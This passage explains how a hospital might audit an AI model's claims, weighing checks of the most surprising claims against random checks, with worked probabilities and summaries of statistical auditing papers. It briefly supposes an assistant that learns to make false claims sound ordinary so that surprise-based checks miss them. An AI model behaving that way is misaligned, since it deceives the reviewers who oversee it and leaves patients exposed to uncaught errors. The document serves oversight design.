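| Three in the top ten, two at random among the other 30 | 47% | 65% | 87% |

Random checks waste effort if surprise is a good guide to which claims are false. Suppose each of two false claims independently has a 60% chance of being among the ten most surprising. A reviewer who picks every check from those ten misses both false claims 48% of the time, compared with 62% for a reviewer who splits the checks between those ten and random claims. But if the chance is only 10%, because the assistant has learned to make false claims sound ordinary, splitting the checks works better. The reviewer then misses both 83% of the time, compared with 90% when picking every check from the top ten.

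### Why some checks should stay random

A hospital that checks only the most surprising claims can't find out which of these situations it is in. It never finds the false claims among the other 30, so the measure appears to catch them all. If the measure works, checking some claims at random instead means missing some errors now, but random checks can reveal when the measure has stopped working. They are also harder to game, since nobody knows in advance which claims they will cover.

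Under the split, the reviewer checks 2 of the 30 less surprising claims, so each false claim found there stands for about 15. Each false claim found in the top ten stands for about 3.3. Adding these up over many reports gives an estimate of how many claims are false and what share of them the measure ranks in the top ten. If the reviewer found no false claims in 200 random checks of less surprising claims, over 100 reports, the hospital could be 95% confident that fewer than 1.5% of those claims are false, which could still mean nearly one false claim in every two reports.

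Statisticians face a similar choice when they can verify only some of an AI model's predictions. *Active Statistical Inference* (2024) recommends verifying uncertain predictions more often, along with some uniform random sampling, because a badly wrong prediction can have an uncertainty score near zero. Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, adjust the mix to the quality of the uncertainty scores, so that the estimate is never worse than with random sampling alone. In a simulation in *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (2026), sampling by uncertainty typically worked best when uniform sampling made up three-quarters of the mix, although the paper's own method needed little or no uniform sampling. These methods are designed to produce an accurate estimate rather than to catch the most errors, so a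 hospital shouldn't copy the three-quarters figure.

Random checks alone find rare errors slowly. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) calculates that, if 25% of items fail, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. By the same calculation, a 2% failure rate requires 228 audits. The paper recommends making some audits random and relying more on signs of risk when failures are rare.

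Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, describe a rule that uses random checks to decide how many targeted ones to make. An expert checks every output whose confidence score is below a threshold, plus a random share γ of the rest. The hospital chooses α, the share of the assistant's errors that it will allow to go unchecked. Whenever a check finds an error, the threshold moves by a fixed step size η multiplied by

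$$\frac{1-\pi-\alpha}{\pi}$$

where π is the probability that the output would be checked. Suppose α is 10% and γ is 5%. An error found below the threshold had a π of 1, so it lowers the threshold by 0.1 steps. An error found by a random check had a π of 0.05, so it raises the threshold by 17 steps, and the expert then checks many more outputs. The difference is so large because each error found at random stands for about 20 that nobody checked.

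The rule works even with poor scores, which only mean more checking, provided that the expert recognises every error in the outputs they check. But its guarantee is weaker when errors are few. The gap between the actual share of unchecked errors and α is at most (1/η + 1/γ) divided by the expected number of errors. With γ at 5% and 20 expected errors, this limit exceeds 100 percentage points, so it guarantees nothing. Guaranteeing a gap of at most 10 points would take more than 200 expected errors, or over 10,000 outputs if 2% are wrong. A hospital where errors are rare would need to pool its random checks over months before it could rely on them to set the threshold.
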